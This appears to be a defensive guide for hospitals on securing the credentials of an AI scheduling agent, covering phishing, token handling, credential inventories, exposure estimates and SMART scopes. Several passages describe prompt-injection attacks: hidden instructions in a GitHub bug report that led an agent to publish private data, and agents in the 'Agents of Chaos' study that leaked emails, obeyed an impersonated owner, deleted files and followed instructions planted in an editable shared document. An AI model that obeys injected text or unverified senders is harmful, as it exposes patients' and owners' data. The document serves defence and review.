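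The flaw affects only servers that use oatpp-mcp with an older method of sending messages over the web. JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) rates its severity as medium. JFrog demonstrated the attack on a test server, not on a hospital's system. Similar mistakes occur outside MCP. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested CORAL, another system for connecting agents, and found authentication and authorization failures at the gateway that streams messages to agents.

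The July 2026 version of MCP isn't fully compatible with earlier ones, so some vendors will probably run older servers for a while. A reviewer should ask which version each tool server uses. For servers that still have session IDs, Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* recommends checking on every request that the caller is the one who opened the session, and ending the session when the caller's token expires or is revoked. The vendor can test the caller check by sending one user's session ID with another user's token, which the server should refuse.

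### Tricking someone into approving access

An attacker can also persuade someone to grant new access instead of copying an existing session. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an app with a real provider, such as an email service, and under some pretext sends the victim a link to the provider's genuine permission screen. If the victim approves, the provider issues tokens to the attacker's app, which can then read and send the victim's email.

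The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes a campaign that has run since late 2025. The attackers pose as officials, journalists or event organizers and send links that supposedly lead to a shared file or an invitation. They have targeted the personal accounts of prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The notice doesn't mention clinical agents or EHRs, but the American Hospital Association passed it on to hospitals.

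Neither the password nor the second login step protects the victim. The usual advice to check that the login page is genuine doesn't help either, because the page is genuine.

Device-code phishing exploits a sign-in method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as smart TVs and printers. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on another device to approve the connection. The attacker starts this sign-in on their own device and persuades the victim to enter the code on the provider's real page. The victim thinks this will open a document, but it gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account.

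This method has become easy to buy. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warns of a subscription service, first seen in April 2026, that supplies AI-written phishing messages and collects the resulting tokens. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) cites the security company Push Security, which found that the number of phishing pages using the technique had risen about 37-fold by early 2026. The starting number may have been very small, so the increase is better evidence that the technique is spreading than that it is common.

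Changing the password doesn't remove the attacker's access in either case. The provider checked the password before issuing the tokens and doesn't check it again when the attacker's app uses or renews them. According to the FBI's September notice, a victim of consent phishing can end the access only by invalidating the token in the account's security settings. Staff who reset a password after a suspicious message may therefore think they have fixed the problem while the attacker can still read their email.

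Consent phishing is harder to use directly against an EHR because users can approve only apps registered with the hospital's authorization server. The scheduling agent is at greater risk through the email and file-sharing accounts of the people who run it. If an engineer at the vendor approves a malicious app, the attacker can search the engineer's messages for keys colleagues have pasted there.

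These attacks leave a clearer trace than copying a cookie does. The provider normally records that the user approved an app or signed in with a device code, and later requests carry the identity of the new app. But someone has to review those records, and an unfamiliar app doesn't stand out at a hospital where staff connect new AI tools every week.

Requiring an administrator to approve new apps prevents most staff from granting this access by mistake. The FBI's May notice recommends blocking device-code sign-in for all users, with limited exceptions for business processes that need it. The hospital should first check what uses this method, since an agent running on a server without a screen may need an exception.

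An attacker can also get a session by tricking someone into helping with an ordinary login. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026) describes an attack on the security company ReliaQuest on August 22, 2026. The attackers used phone calls and a fake copy of the company's single sign-on page to obtain a password, then got someone to approve the login request on their phone. This gave the attackers a working session on the page where staff open their applications.

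The attackers got no further because ReliaQuest's systems also checked for a device the company trusted, and they didn't have one. Health-ISAC reports that they reached no internal applications or customer data. This is only one case, but it shows the value of checking the device again when a user opens an application, even after a successful login.

MCP can give attackers another way to get approval by deceit. Some tool servers connect many agents to an outside service through a single client ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its permission screen the next time. An attacker who gets the user to click a link can then obtain access the user never approved.

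The Model Context Protocol requires these go-between servers to ask for the user's consent separately for each client and to send authorization codes only to the exact address that the client registered. The July 2026 version discourages the automatic registration method that makes the attack possible, but servers that still support it remain vulnerable.

### Steering an agent that keeps its own credentials

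A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate authority someone else exploits for their own purposes. An ordinary text message can turn the scheduling agent into one. Patients can text it about their own appointments, but its overnight token may cover all 400,000 patients. Suppose a man texts to ask when his former wife is next due at the clinic. The EHR receives a valid request from the agent, with no information about who prompted it, and returns the appointment. Only the agent's software can prevent this, by checking whose phone number the message came from and limiting the search to that patient.

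Prompt injection lets an attacker do the same thing through text that the agent reads while working for someone else. In the best-known demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected an agent to a GitHub account with both public and private repositories. They hid instructions in a bug report on a public repository, where anyone can post one.

The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open bug reports. The agent read the malicious report, collected information from the private repositories and published it in the public repository. The published information included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and newer models may resist this particular attack. But the attack didn't depend on a bug in GitHub's MCP server, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix it by changing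 the server alone.

By default, the software asked the user to approve each action, which might have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The scheduling agent has no such approval step overnight.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identifies three conditions that make such an attack possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The scheduling agent meets all three because it can read appointments, receive texts from patients and reply to them. Removing any one of these conditions would block this route. The last is probably the easiest to restrict. If the agent can text only the phone number in the patient's record, using fixed messages with a date and time filled in, an attacker can't use those texts to get other patients' details.

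Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. The equivalent in a hospital would be one patient per session, which suits most daytime requests but not the overnight work of filling cancelled slots, where the agent has to compare many patients. For that work, ordinary software could choose the next patient on the waiting list and start a new session for each conversation, so that text from one patient never reaches a session that holds another's data.

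Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a vendor can also build them into its own tools. GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets. Scanning could stop an agent from publishing an API key but probably wouldn't have caught the salary, which doesn't look like a credential. A hospital that scans its agent's outgoing messages for keys would similarly let a patient's diagnosis through.

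### What agents disclosed in a live test

*Agents of Chaos* looks more broadly at how people can talk agents into misusing their access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a virtual machine. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless the requests looked obviously harmful. One researcher, who never had the password or a token for the mailbox, told an agent that he urgently needed to solve a problem with lost emails. The agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

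In another test, Shapira and colleagues planted invented personal details in an owner's email. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when someone asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. An instruction such as "never reveal a diagnosis" could fail in the same way if the scheduling agent forwards an appointment comment that contains one. Not giving the agent access to the comment would be safer.

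The agents were also poor at checking who was giving them instructions. When a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's, the agent noticed that his account ID was different and refused to help. But when he opened a new private chat under the same false name, the agent had no record of the mismatch. It accepted him as the owner and followed his instructions to delete its files and change who had administrative access. A clinical agent that takes instructions by chat should therefore rely on a verified account ID, which ordinary software checks before the message reaches the model.

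One researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a shared document of rules that he could edit. He later added instructions, and the agent followed them, removing people from a chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. Many clinics keep their booking rules in a shared document. If the scheduling agent reads that document every night, anyone who can edit it can change what the agent does, even if they have no EHR account.

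The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to alter email records directly on the disk, although it could have, and would work only through the email system's normal interface. Another rejected more than fourteen variations of a message that used fake system commands to claim special authority. But one researcher succeeded in impersonating the owner after several others had failed. An attacker can often keep trying too, so a few refusals in a vendor's demonstration are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

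Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how often an agent will fail. Their agents also had far more freedom than a clinical agent should have, including unrestricted use of the command line. An agent limited to the sixteen functions on Amazon Connect Health's list couldn't have deleted its own files, but it could still have disclosed data to the wrong person, because one of those functions looks up patients.

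They argue that prompt injection can't be completely fixed in current agents, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell who wrote them. If they are right, the controls that matter most are outside the model.

Several common defenses against credential theft don't help when an agent is tricked into misusing its access. A key-bound token works normally because the agent holds the key, and an agent whose token expires every few minutes gets another. The EHR's logs record valid requests from the usual address. To find out what happened, an investigator needs the agent's records of the text it read and the tools it called, matched to the EHR's logs by time.

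### Passing a user's token to other services

The confused deputy problem is worse when a tool server has broad access of its own. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices* explains that if a server acts with its own privileges instead of the requesting user's, someone with few permissions can use it to reach data they shouldn't see. An obvious solution is for the agent to give the user's token to the tool server, which forwards it to the EHR. The EHR would then apply the user's permissions, and the server would need no access of its own.

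The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this practice, which it calls token passthrough. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it. To call another system, the server must use a separate token from that system's authorization server.

The rule limits what an attacker can steal from each server. Suppose the scheduling agent sends the same EHR token to a booking server, a messaging server and a travel-time server. All three can read patient records as the scheduling agent, and so can anyone who breaks into one of them or finds the token in its logs. If each server has its own token, someone who breaks into the travel-time server gets no token that the EHR will accept.

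Passing tokens along also makes an incident harder to investigate. The EHR's logs may show requests as coming from the scheduler's app when a tool server sent them. Model Context Protocol also warns that the practice can bypass request limits or other checks that depend on knowing which program is calling.

The rule works only if each token identifies the service it is meant for and each service checks that the tokens it receives are meant for it. MCP requires agents to specify the intended service when they request a token, but not every authorization server supports this. Even a token that identifies its service is still a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it at that service.

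A reviewer can check this by asking the vendor to trace one request for a test patient from the agent to the EHR and show which token each program received, with the secret part masked. If the same token appears at two services, the vendor is probably passing it along. The vendor should also send a tool server a valid token meant for another service and show that the server rejects it.

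## Listing an agent's credentials and estimating what a thief could do

When a vendor reports a break-in, the hospital has to work out which credentials the intruder may have, what each one gives access to and who can cancel it. That can take days if nobody has a list. A list also lets a reviewer estimate, before the agent goes live, how much damage a thief could do with each credential.

### What to write down

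The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) advises hospitals to treat AI agents as "a new category of insider" and to manage their credentials as strictly as those of privileged service accounts, which software uses for administrative work. It also tells hospitals to record each AI system's business owner, technical owner, vendor contacts and connections to other systems, along with each agent's identity and permissions.

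These records describe the agent as a whole. But one agent usually holds several credentials, which expire at different times and which different companies have to cancel, so each credential needs its own row. The holder is whoever stores the credential. The owner is the person who decides whether it should still exist, and who gets the phone call if someone steals it. For the invented scheduling agent, the inventory might look like this, with names in place of the job titles:

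| Credential | Holder | Owner | What it permits | Expires | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime access token | Vendor's app server | Appointment desk manager | Reading contact details and changing appointments, within the scheduler's own permissions | After one hour | The hospital revokes it, if its authorization server can; otherwise it runs out |
| Daytime refresh token | Vendor's app server | Appointment desk manager | Getting new daytime access tokens | When the scheduler logs out | The hospital revokes it at the authorization server |
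| Daytime signing key | Vendor's key storage | Head of EHR integration | Proving the app's identity when it asks for tokens | Never | The hospital disables the daytime client |
| Overnight signing key | Vendor's key storage | Head of EHR integration | Getting new overnight access tokens | Never | The hospital disables the overnight client |
| Overnight access token | Vendor's overnight service | Head of EHR integration | Reading contact details and changing appointments for all 400,000 patients | After five minutes | It runs out |
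| Text-messaging API key | Vendor's configuration file | Appointment desk manager | Sending texts in the hospital's name and reading old ones | Never | The vendor cancels it with the messaging company |
| Language-model API key | Vendor's configuration file | Vendor's security lead | Using the model at the vendor's expense | Never | The vendor cancels it with the model provider |

Four of the seven credentials never expire, so a thief who copied one on the day the agent went live could still use it years later unless someone had replaced it. The contract should specify how quickly the vendor will cancel the two API keys, because in this example the vendor holds those accounts and the hospital can't cancel the keys itself. If the vendor uses the same signing key for both versions of the agent, the inventory should include this, since a single theft would affect both.

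The inventory should never contain the secrets themselves, because a spreadsheet of working keys would be an obvious target. A client ID or the last few characters of an API key is enough to identify a credential.

Someone should recheck the list when an owner leaves and whenever the vendor updates the agent. The council warns that updates to AI systems can reset security settings to their defaults, which might widen an agent's permissions without anyone at the hospital deciding to.

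### Why inventories miss agents

Many health organizations work from incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). They also often can't see which AI components those vendors get from subcontractors.

Staff add to the problem by adopting AI tools on their own. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of health leaders reported that unapproved deployment happened "at least occasionally" (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). A hospital where one department once signed up for a transcription tool would therefore count the same as one with dozens of unapproved agents. The question also covered AI tools in general, so 72% isn't the share of organizations with an unapproved agent, let alone one that holds EHR credentials.

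The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, but Imprivata benefits if the 72% figure worries people, because it sells hospitals an identity product that keeps a registry of authorized agents and finds unmanaged ones.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents estimated that AI agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows, but only 28% of organizations had agents in production. Perhaps only organizations that already used agents answered the question about workflows, or perhaps many respondents counted simpler AI tools as agents.

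TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 37% of surveyed organizations had an ad hoc or unapproved way of giving identities and permissions to the agents they knew about. An agent set up this way may run under an employee's account or use another program's key, in which case it won't appear in any list of registered agents.

Having a chief AI officer doesn't seem to prevent staff from deploying agents without IT approval. Among leaders at organizations with a chief AI officer, 73% said that staff could do this, compared with 54% at organizations with a chief information officer. Organizations that appoint a chief AI officer may already use more AI, so the difference doesn't show that the appointment makes unapproved deployment more likely.

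Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports on a survey of 151 leaders by Paubox, which sells secure email to health organizations. Nearly nine in ten said security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code that touches patient data before it went live. Yet 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security knowing, which may be because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. More than half also said AI-generated code had contributed to hardcoded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the code itself. A small script that an office manager builds with an AI coding assistant could contain a working key that nobody has recorded.

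In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey of health professionals and administrators, 40% had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. None of these surveys counted credentials, but they suggest that a hospital will miss a lot if it builds its inventory by asking departments what they use.

Starting with the systems that issue credentials is better, because the authorization server records every registered client and the EHR records every backend account. Staff can compare these records with the inventory. Any client without an owner either belongs to an agent missing from the inventory or provides access that nobody needs.

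This method won't find an agent that works through a clinician's own login, because the EHR has no separate entry for it. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* describes another survey in which nearly half of respondents said their organizations registered AI identities separately from human ones. At many of the other organizations, an agent may well appear in the records as a person.

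### How many records a thief could read

For any credential that can read patient records, a reviewer can make a rough estimate with this formula:

**records exposed = min(S, r × T)**

A thief can read the records of at most S or r × T patients, whichever is smaller, where S is the number of patients within the credential's scope, r is the number of records per second that the server allows, and T is the number of seconds until the credential stops working. The smaller number applies because both the scope and the time available limit what the thief can read.

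Suppose the EHR lets the scheduling agent read ten records a second. An overnight access token lasts five minutes, so a thief who steals one as soon as the server issues it can read 3,000 records. With a one-hour daytime token, the thief can read 36,000. A thief with a refresh token or signing key can keep getting new access tokens and read all 400,000 records in about 11 hours.

The hospital could instead limit the agent to 6,000 upcoming patients, including those on the waiting list for a slot. The estimates then change as follows:

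| Stolen credential | 400,000 patients in scope | 6,000 patients in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute access token | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One-hour access token | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| Refresh token or signing key | 400,000, after about 11 hours | 6,000, after ten minutes |

Narrowing the scope doesn't reduce the loss from a stolen five-minute token, which expires before the thief can read 6,000 records. But it reduces the loss from a stolen signing key by more than 98%, and shortening the life of access tokens wouldn't reduce that loss at all. A hospital that can make only one of these changes should usually narrow the scope.

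The estimate for the refresh token is a worst case. It assumes that the thief also has the daytime signing key, which the app uses to prove its identity when it renews a token, and that the refresh token keeps working after the scheduler goes home. If the token stops working when the scheduler logs out, as in the inventory above, a thief who stole it at the start of an eight-hour shift could read about 288,000 records.

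S and T come from the inventory. To find r, the hospital will probably have to ask the EHR company or run a test with invented patients. The rate has to be in patients per second, which may be very different from requests per second, because one FHIR search can return a page of many patients. If each page holds 50, a thief making ten requests a second can retrieve 500 patients a second, and the five-minute token exposes 150,000 records instead of 3,000. A thief who wants everything in each patient's chart may need many requests per patient and would therefore reach far fewer patients.

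### Where the formula fails

FHIR's bulk export function lets a client request data for a whole group of patients in a single request. The server prepares the files in the background, and the client downloads them when they are ready. A limit on requests per second does little to slow the export, so if a credential permits bulk export, the reviewer should assume that a thief could take every record in scope.

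A short-lived token isn't a reliable defense against bulk export. It might expire before the files are ready, but HL7's rules for bulk export allow a server to provide download addresses that work without a token. The scheduling agent doesn't need bulk export, so the hospital can deny it that permission.

If a thief has the signing key, the expiry time of each access token hardly matters, because the authorization server will keep issuing new ones. T is then the time it takes someone to discover the theft and cancel the key. Reading all 400,000 records at ten a second would take about 11 hours and use about 134 consecutive five-minute tokens. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives two days as an example of a deadline for vendors to report AI-related incidents. Even if the vendor noticed the theft immediately, a warning sent at that deadline would arrive about a day and a half after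 the thief had finished.

The same problem arises if a thief finds a place where access tokens regularly leak, such as a debugging log. The thief can collect a new token whenever the old one expires, until someone fixes the leak.

The number of records is also a poor measure of harm. The man in the earlier example needs only one record to learn when his former wife is due at the clinic. A list of 3,000 appointments at an HIV clinic could hurt people more than a list of 36,000 phone numbers. Beside the estimate, the reviewer should therefore note what each record contains, especially anything the agent doesn't need for its work.

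The text-messaging key needs its own estimate because it gives access to the messaging company's system, not the EHR. If that company keeps old messages, a thief could read the phone number and appointment time of everyone the agent has ever texted. Limiting the EHR scope to the 6,000 patients with upcoming appointments wouldn't protect people whose appointments were last year.

### Two breaches at Veradigm

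Veradigm, a US health records company formerly called Allscripts, has reported two breaches that began with credentials taken from another organization. Neither is reported to have involved an AI agent, but they show how much the loss depends on what the credential gives access to.

Around December 15, 2024, an intruder used a credential taken from one of Veradigm's customers to access a Veradigm storage account, according to Veradigm's *Data Security Notice*. The account also held data about other customers' patients, potentially including diagnoses, medications, test results and Social Security numbers. Veradigm learned of the intrusion on July 1, 2025, through a third party that was investigating the customer's security incident. The breach affected 2,672,036 people, according to an update to The HIPAA Journal's *Veradigm Announces Data Breach Affecting Several Customers* (2025).

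The long delay doesn't prove that the intruder had access the whole time. The length of access may not have mattered much, since someone who can open a storage account can copy whole files instead of requesting records one patient at a time.

The other practices couldn't have listed this credential in their inventories, because it belonged to a different customer. *3 health systems hit by Veradigm data breach* (Becker's Hospital Review) cites a DataBreaches.net report that three health systems were apparently affected. One of their clinics stopped using Veradigm in 2021, so some of its patients' data was evidently still in the account three years later. A hospital should ask its agent's vendor whether one customer's credential can open another customer's data, and when the vendor deletes the data of customers who leave.

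The breach that Veradigm disclosed in September 2026 is closer to what could happen to the scheduling agent. An intruder broke into the systems of one of Veradigm's vendors and took credentials for an API that the vendor used to provide services to Veradigm's customers. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach* (Greig, 2026), Veradigm said that the intruder downloaded patients' personal data, in some cases including Social Security numbers, but that "no clinical or medical data was involved". Veradigm also said that the intruder could reach only that API, not Veradigm's networks, servers or databases.

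The filing said that "a small number" of customers were affected, in the words of The HIPAA Journal's *Veradigm Discloses Third Party Data Breach as Hackers Threaten to Publish Data* (2026), but didn't say how many patients were. The figure of 3.5 million patient records comes from The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that listed Veradigm on its leak site a few days before the filing. The gang was threatening to publish the data unless it received a ransom, so it had a reason to exaggerate. One patient might also have several records.

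The company's account also deserves some caution, because its investigation was still going on and early figures can be far too low. When Veradigm began notifying people about the 2024 breach, reports to two states covered at least 70,000 people, and the eventual total was about 38 times as high. The gang's number is also possible. At ten records a second, copying 3.5 million records would take about four days, though Veradigm's interface may have been faster or slower.

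The two sides disagree less about the kind of data. The HIPAA Journal's description of the gang's post mentions names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, but no diagnoses or test results. If that is right, the narrow interface probably kept the intruder away from clinical data, unlike the storage account in 2024. But it didn't protect the Social Security numbers, which an agent that books appointments almost certainly doesn't need. A hospital can check whether its interface returns them anyway.

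### When a thief can change records

The formula doesn't work for a credential that can change records, because one altered entry can do more harm than thousands of copied ones. Suppose a thief deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. The next doctor who prescribes an antibiotic sees no allergy, and the EHR's automatic warning may not appear because it relies on the same entry. The patient could have a severe reaction before anyone suspects the record is wrong.

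When someone copies data, the hospital may have time to warn patients before anyone misuses it. Clinicians act on an altered record in the normal course of their work, sometimes within minutes. A change made with a stolen agent credential also looks like the agent's routine work. The reviewer can go through the agent's write permissions one at a time and ask how long a harmful change would probably last:

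| Permission | Example of a harmful change | When someone would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel appointments | Cancelling a follow-up scan due in six months | When the patient or the referring doctor asks about it |
| Send messages | Telling a patient to stop taking a blood thinner | Perhaps only after the patient becomes ill |
| Change allergies | Deleting a penicillin allergy | When the patient mentions it or has a reaction |
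| Change orders | Doubling the dose of a drug | When a pharmacist or nurse checks it, if they spot the error |

The scheduling agent can't change allergies or orders, but a thief could still use its access to do harm on a large scale. If the EHR accepts ten changes a second, a thief with a token that lasts five minutes could cancel 3,000 appointments. A thief who also had the text-messaging key could tell those patients that the clinic would contact them with a new date. Many would wait, and the hospital might not hear from them for weeks.

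Repairing the records could take much longer than changing them. EHRs generally keep earlier versions of an entry, so staff can restore the right version once they know which entries are wrong. But if the thief had the signing key, the false changes and the agent's genuine ones would appear under the same client ID, and staff might have to check everything done under that ID since the theft. By then the EHR might also have sent the false information to a pharmacy or another hospital.

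These harms are inferred from what the credentials permit. Bettelheim mentions altered doctors' orders only as a possibility. Imprivata's *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare* warns of disrupted scheduling, pharmacy and laboratory work, and of improper insurance claims. HIT Consultant, in an article about Imprivata's product, adds that an agent could corrupt medication lists. None of the three sources describes a case in which someone used a credential stolen from an AI agent to alter a patient's record. Some of Imprivata's examples involve an agent that malfunctions and repeats the same mistake many times, without any thief.

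The theft of patient data is much better documented than unauthorized changes to it. In both Veradigm breaches, attackers copied patient data using stolen credentials, although the credentials did not come from AI agents. The closest evidence about unauthorized changes comes from outside medicine. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher without the owner's credentials persuaded an agent to delete its own files.

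The lack of known cases of criminals altering records is only mildly reassuring. Most have little reason to do so, because they can make money by copying records and threatening to publish them. But someone who quietly changed a few records might never be discovered, since they would have no need to announce it, as gangs that steal data usually do to collect a ransom.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises that AI should recommend medication changes and order modifications, not carry them out. A hospital can enforce this by giving the agent a credential that can't sign orders. If the hospital only instructs the model not to sign them, a thief with the agent's credential can still sign orders by sending requests directly to the EHR.

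## Choosing the agent's identity and limiting its permissions

What a thief can do with an agent's stolen credentials depends largely on whose identity the agent uses and what its tokens allow. The hospital chooses both before the agent goes live, when they are much easier to get right than after staff depend on the agent.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in as a clinician, share an account with other software, have its own identity, or use a token that names both the agent and the user it is working for.

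| Identity | What a thief gets | What the EHR's log shows | When it may be the only workable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician's login | Everything the clinician can see and do | The clinician | The EHR has no interface for the task, so the agent must use the screens |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account, but perhaps not which program used it | An older interface accepts only a username and password |
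| The agent's own identity | Everything the hospital has approved for that agent | The agent | The agent runs when no user is logged in |
| Delegation from a user | Only what both the user and the agent may do | The user and the agent | The EHR has to apply each user's own limits |

Letting the agent use a clinician's login is the least secure of these options. If the agent cancels a scan, the EHR logs the cancellation under the doctor's name, and the doctor may have no way to prove otherwise. The hospital also can't lock the agent out without locking out the doctor.

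The EHR company Greenway Health doesn't support writing to records through its FHIR interface, according to its *Authorization Scopes*. If no other interface can book appointments, an agent at a hospital or clinic that uses Greenway has to book them through the EHR's screens. Even then, the hospital or clinic can usually create a separate login for the agent, with a scheduler's permissions instead of a doctor's. The log will then show the agent's name, and staff can disable the login without affecting anyone else.

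Shared service accounts are common in older integrations. Epic still supports a method in which a program sends the username and password of a system-level account with every request. Epic collects information about the calling program automatically with OAuth, but a program that uses a password has to supply its own client ID, so a thief who has the password and knows the ID can send both.

Sharing an account between programs makes a theft worse. Suppose the scheduling agent uses the same account as a program that imports lab results. The account needs permission for both jobs, so a thief who takes the password from the scheduling vendor can also read lab results. Cancelling the password would stop both programs, so staff may hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

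An agent with its own registered identity, as in SMART Backend Services, avoids most of these problems. At a hospital that uses Epic, an administrator must link the agent's client ID to an Epic user account before the agent can get a token. Epic records the agent's requests under that account. The hospital should create a new account for each agent, because two agents sharing one account would be harder to tell apart in the log.

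Using its own identity is the right choice for the overnight scheduling agent, which isn't working for any particular user, but a poor choice for the daytime agent. If the daytime agent used its own identity, the EHR would apply the agent's permissions to every request, whichever scheduler had made it. The vendor's software would then have to enforce each scheduler's limits, and any mistake would make the agent a confused deputy.

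In March 2023, Epic stopped accepting new registrations for one design with this weakness, in which apps that worked alongside Epic on a clinician's computer could store a private key there and use it to request data. Epic warned that a user might be able to use such a key to bypass the checks on their own account. It recommends using the token from a SMART app launch instead, because that token belongs to the user who opened the app and Epic can check that user's permissions.

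### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The SMART app launch is a simple form of delegation. The EHR can identify which scheduler opened the agent and which client received the token, so it can apply the limits on both.

Delegation gets harder when more programs are involved. A scheduler might log in to the vendor's own website, where the agent calls a tool server that calls the EHR. Each service needs a token issued for it, and a later token may omit the scheduler's identity. The EHR may then receive only the tool server's identity with the request.

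OAuth token exchange is a standard way to keep that information. A program sends one token to an authorization server and receives another for the next service. Ganesan explains that the new token can identify both the subject, on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor making it. Here, the subject is the scheduler and the actor is the scheduling agent. The EHR can refuse the request if either lacks permission, and can record that the agent changed an appointment on the scheduler's behalf.

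If the token names only the scheduler (the subject), the agent's work looks like the scheduler's own. If it names only the agent (the actor), the EHR can't apply the scheduler's limits. Even a token that names both doesn't prove that the scheduler asked for a particular change, because someone may have tricked the agent while the scheduler was logged in.

### Letting the hospital's login system decide

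When one application gets an OAuth token for another, the hospital's login system usually can't detect the connection. A proposed standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), would make the login system part of the process when both applications already use it for single sign-on. For the scheduling agent, the steps would be as follows.

1. A scheduler logs in to the vendor's app through the hospital's login system, which gives the app a signed statement of who the scheduler is.
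2. The app sends the statement back to the login system and asks for access to the EHR. The login system checks that it issued the statement to this app and applies the hospital administrators' rules. It can refuse, or approve fewer scopes than the app requested.
3. If it approves, the login system issues a signed grant that names the scheduler, the app and the EHR's authorization server.
4. The app sends the grant to the EHR's authorization server and proves its own identity. The server checks that the grant is meant for it and that the app sending it is the one named.
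5. The server applies its own rules and decides what access token to issue, if any.

Administrators can decide in one place which applications an agent may reach, while the EHR still controls access to its own records. The scheduler never sees an approval screen, so an attacker can't use one to trick them into approving a malicious app. This protection is incomplete if the EHR still lets users approve apps themselves.

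A thief who steals only the grant can't do much with it, because the EHR's server also requires the app's own credentials. The access token that the server then issues may be more valuable. In an example from the draft, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours, long enough for a thief to read all 400,000 records in the earlier estimate. A hospital that adopts this method should make the access token expire much sooner.

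The proposal requires the grant to name the user and the client application, but naming a separate actor is optional, and Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking an actor's token to future work. So if the vendor runs several agents inside one app, the log may show only the app.

The method also depends on a user having logged in. A login system may accept a refresh token instead of a fresh statement, so the vendor could keep getting grants for a scheduler who has gone home. But the log would then show the agent working overnight on behalf of someone who wasn't there. Using the agent's own identity for that work would make the record more accurate.

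Ganesan reports that companies' login systems have adopted the Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG) for agents, and that MCP uses it too. The specification was still a draft in May 2026, and software has since moved to a later version. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, for example, refers to draft 06. ID-JAG isn't part of SMART 2.2, so an EHR can follow the SMART rules without accepting these grants. A hospital that wants to use them should ask its EHR company for a demonstration with the hospital's own login system.

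### How SMART scopes work

US privacy law gives hospitals a reason besides theft to limit an agent's permissions. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard generally requires them to use and disclose no more patient data than a purpose calls for. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) explains that the standard exempts treatment, and that hospitals usually apply it by giving each role suitable access instead of reviewing every request. An agent that submits insurance claims therefore falls under the standard, while one that helps a doctor choose a drug may not. A hospital can still apply the same principle to every agent.

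Scopes are the main way to limit an agent's permissions in SMART. In version 2, a scope such as `system/Appointment.rs` has three parts and an optional fourth.

The first part of a scope is its level. A `patient/` scope covers one patient, usually the one whose chart is open. A `user/` scope covers the records the logged-in user can access. A `system/` scope covers the records the hospital has approved for a client that runs without a user.

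The second part is the type of record, such as appointments or allergies. An asterisk here means every type. HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* warns that this includes types the server doesn't offer yet. If the EHR later adds genetic data to its FHIR interface, a client with this scope may get access without anyone deciding to grant it.

The letters after the dot state what the client may do:

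- **c** creates a record.
- **r** reads a record whose ID the client already has.
- **u** updates a record.
- **d** deletes a record.
- **s** searches for records that match some criteria.

Permission to write doesn't include permission to read, so a client with only `c` (create) can add records but can't open existing ones. SMART version 1 had only "read" and "write", and a version 2 server treats the old "write" as `cud` (create, update and delete). An agent that asks for permission to write appointments in the version 1 format may also get permission to delete them.

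The optional fourth part is a search filter that limits access. For example, `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` covers a patient's lab results but not their blood pressure readings. The full version also includes an identifier for the code list that "laboratory" comes from.

### Rewriting a broad grant

The vendor might ask for the scope `system/*.cruds` for the overnight agent. This would let the agent create, read, update, delete and search every type of record, up to the limits of its underlying account. The scope is convenient for the vendor because no request will fail for lack of a scope. But if the account has broad permissions, a thief with the signing key could read clinical notes or delete allergy records.

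The agent only fills cancelled slots from the waiting list. If the EHR stores waiting-list entries as appointments, as FHIR allows, four scopes may be enough. The hospital can divide them between two clients, each with its own client ID and signing key:

| Client | Scope | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | `system/Slot.rs` | Finding open times |
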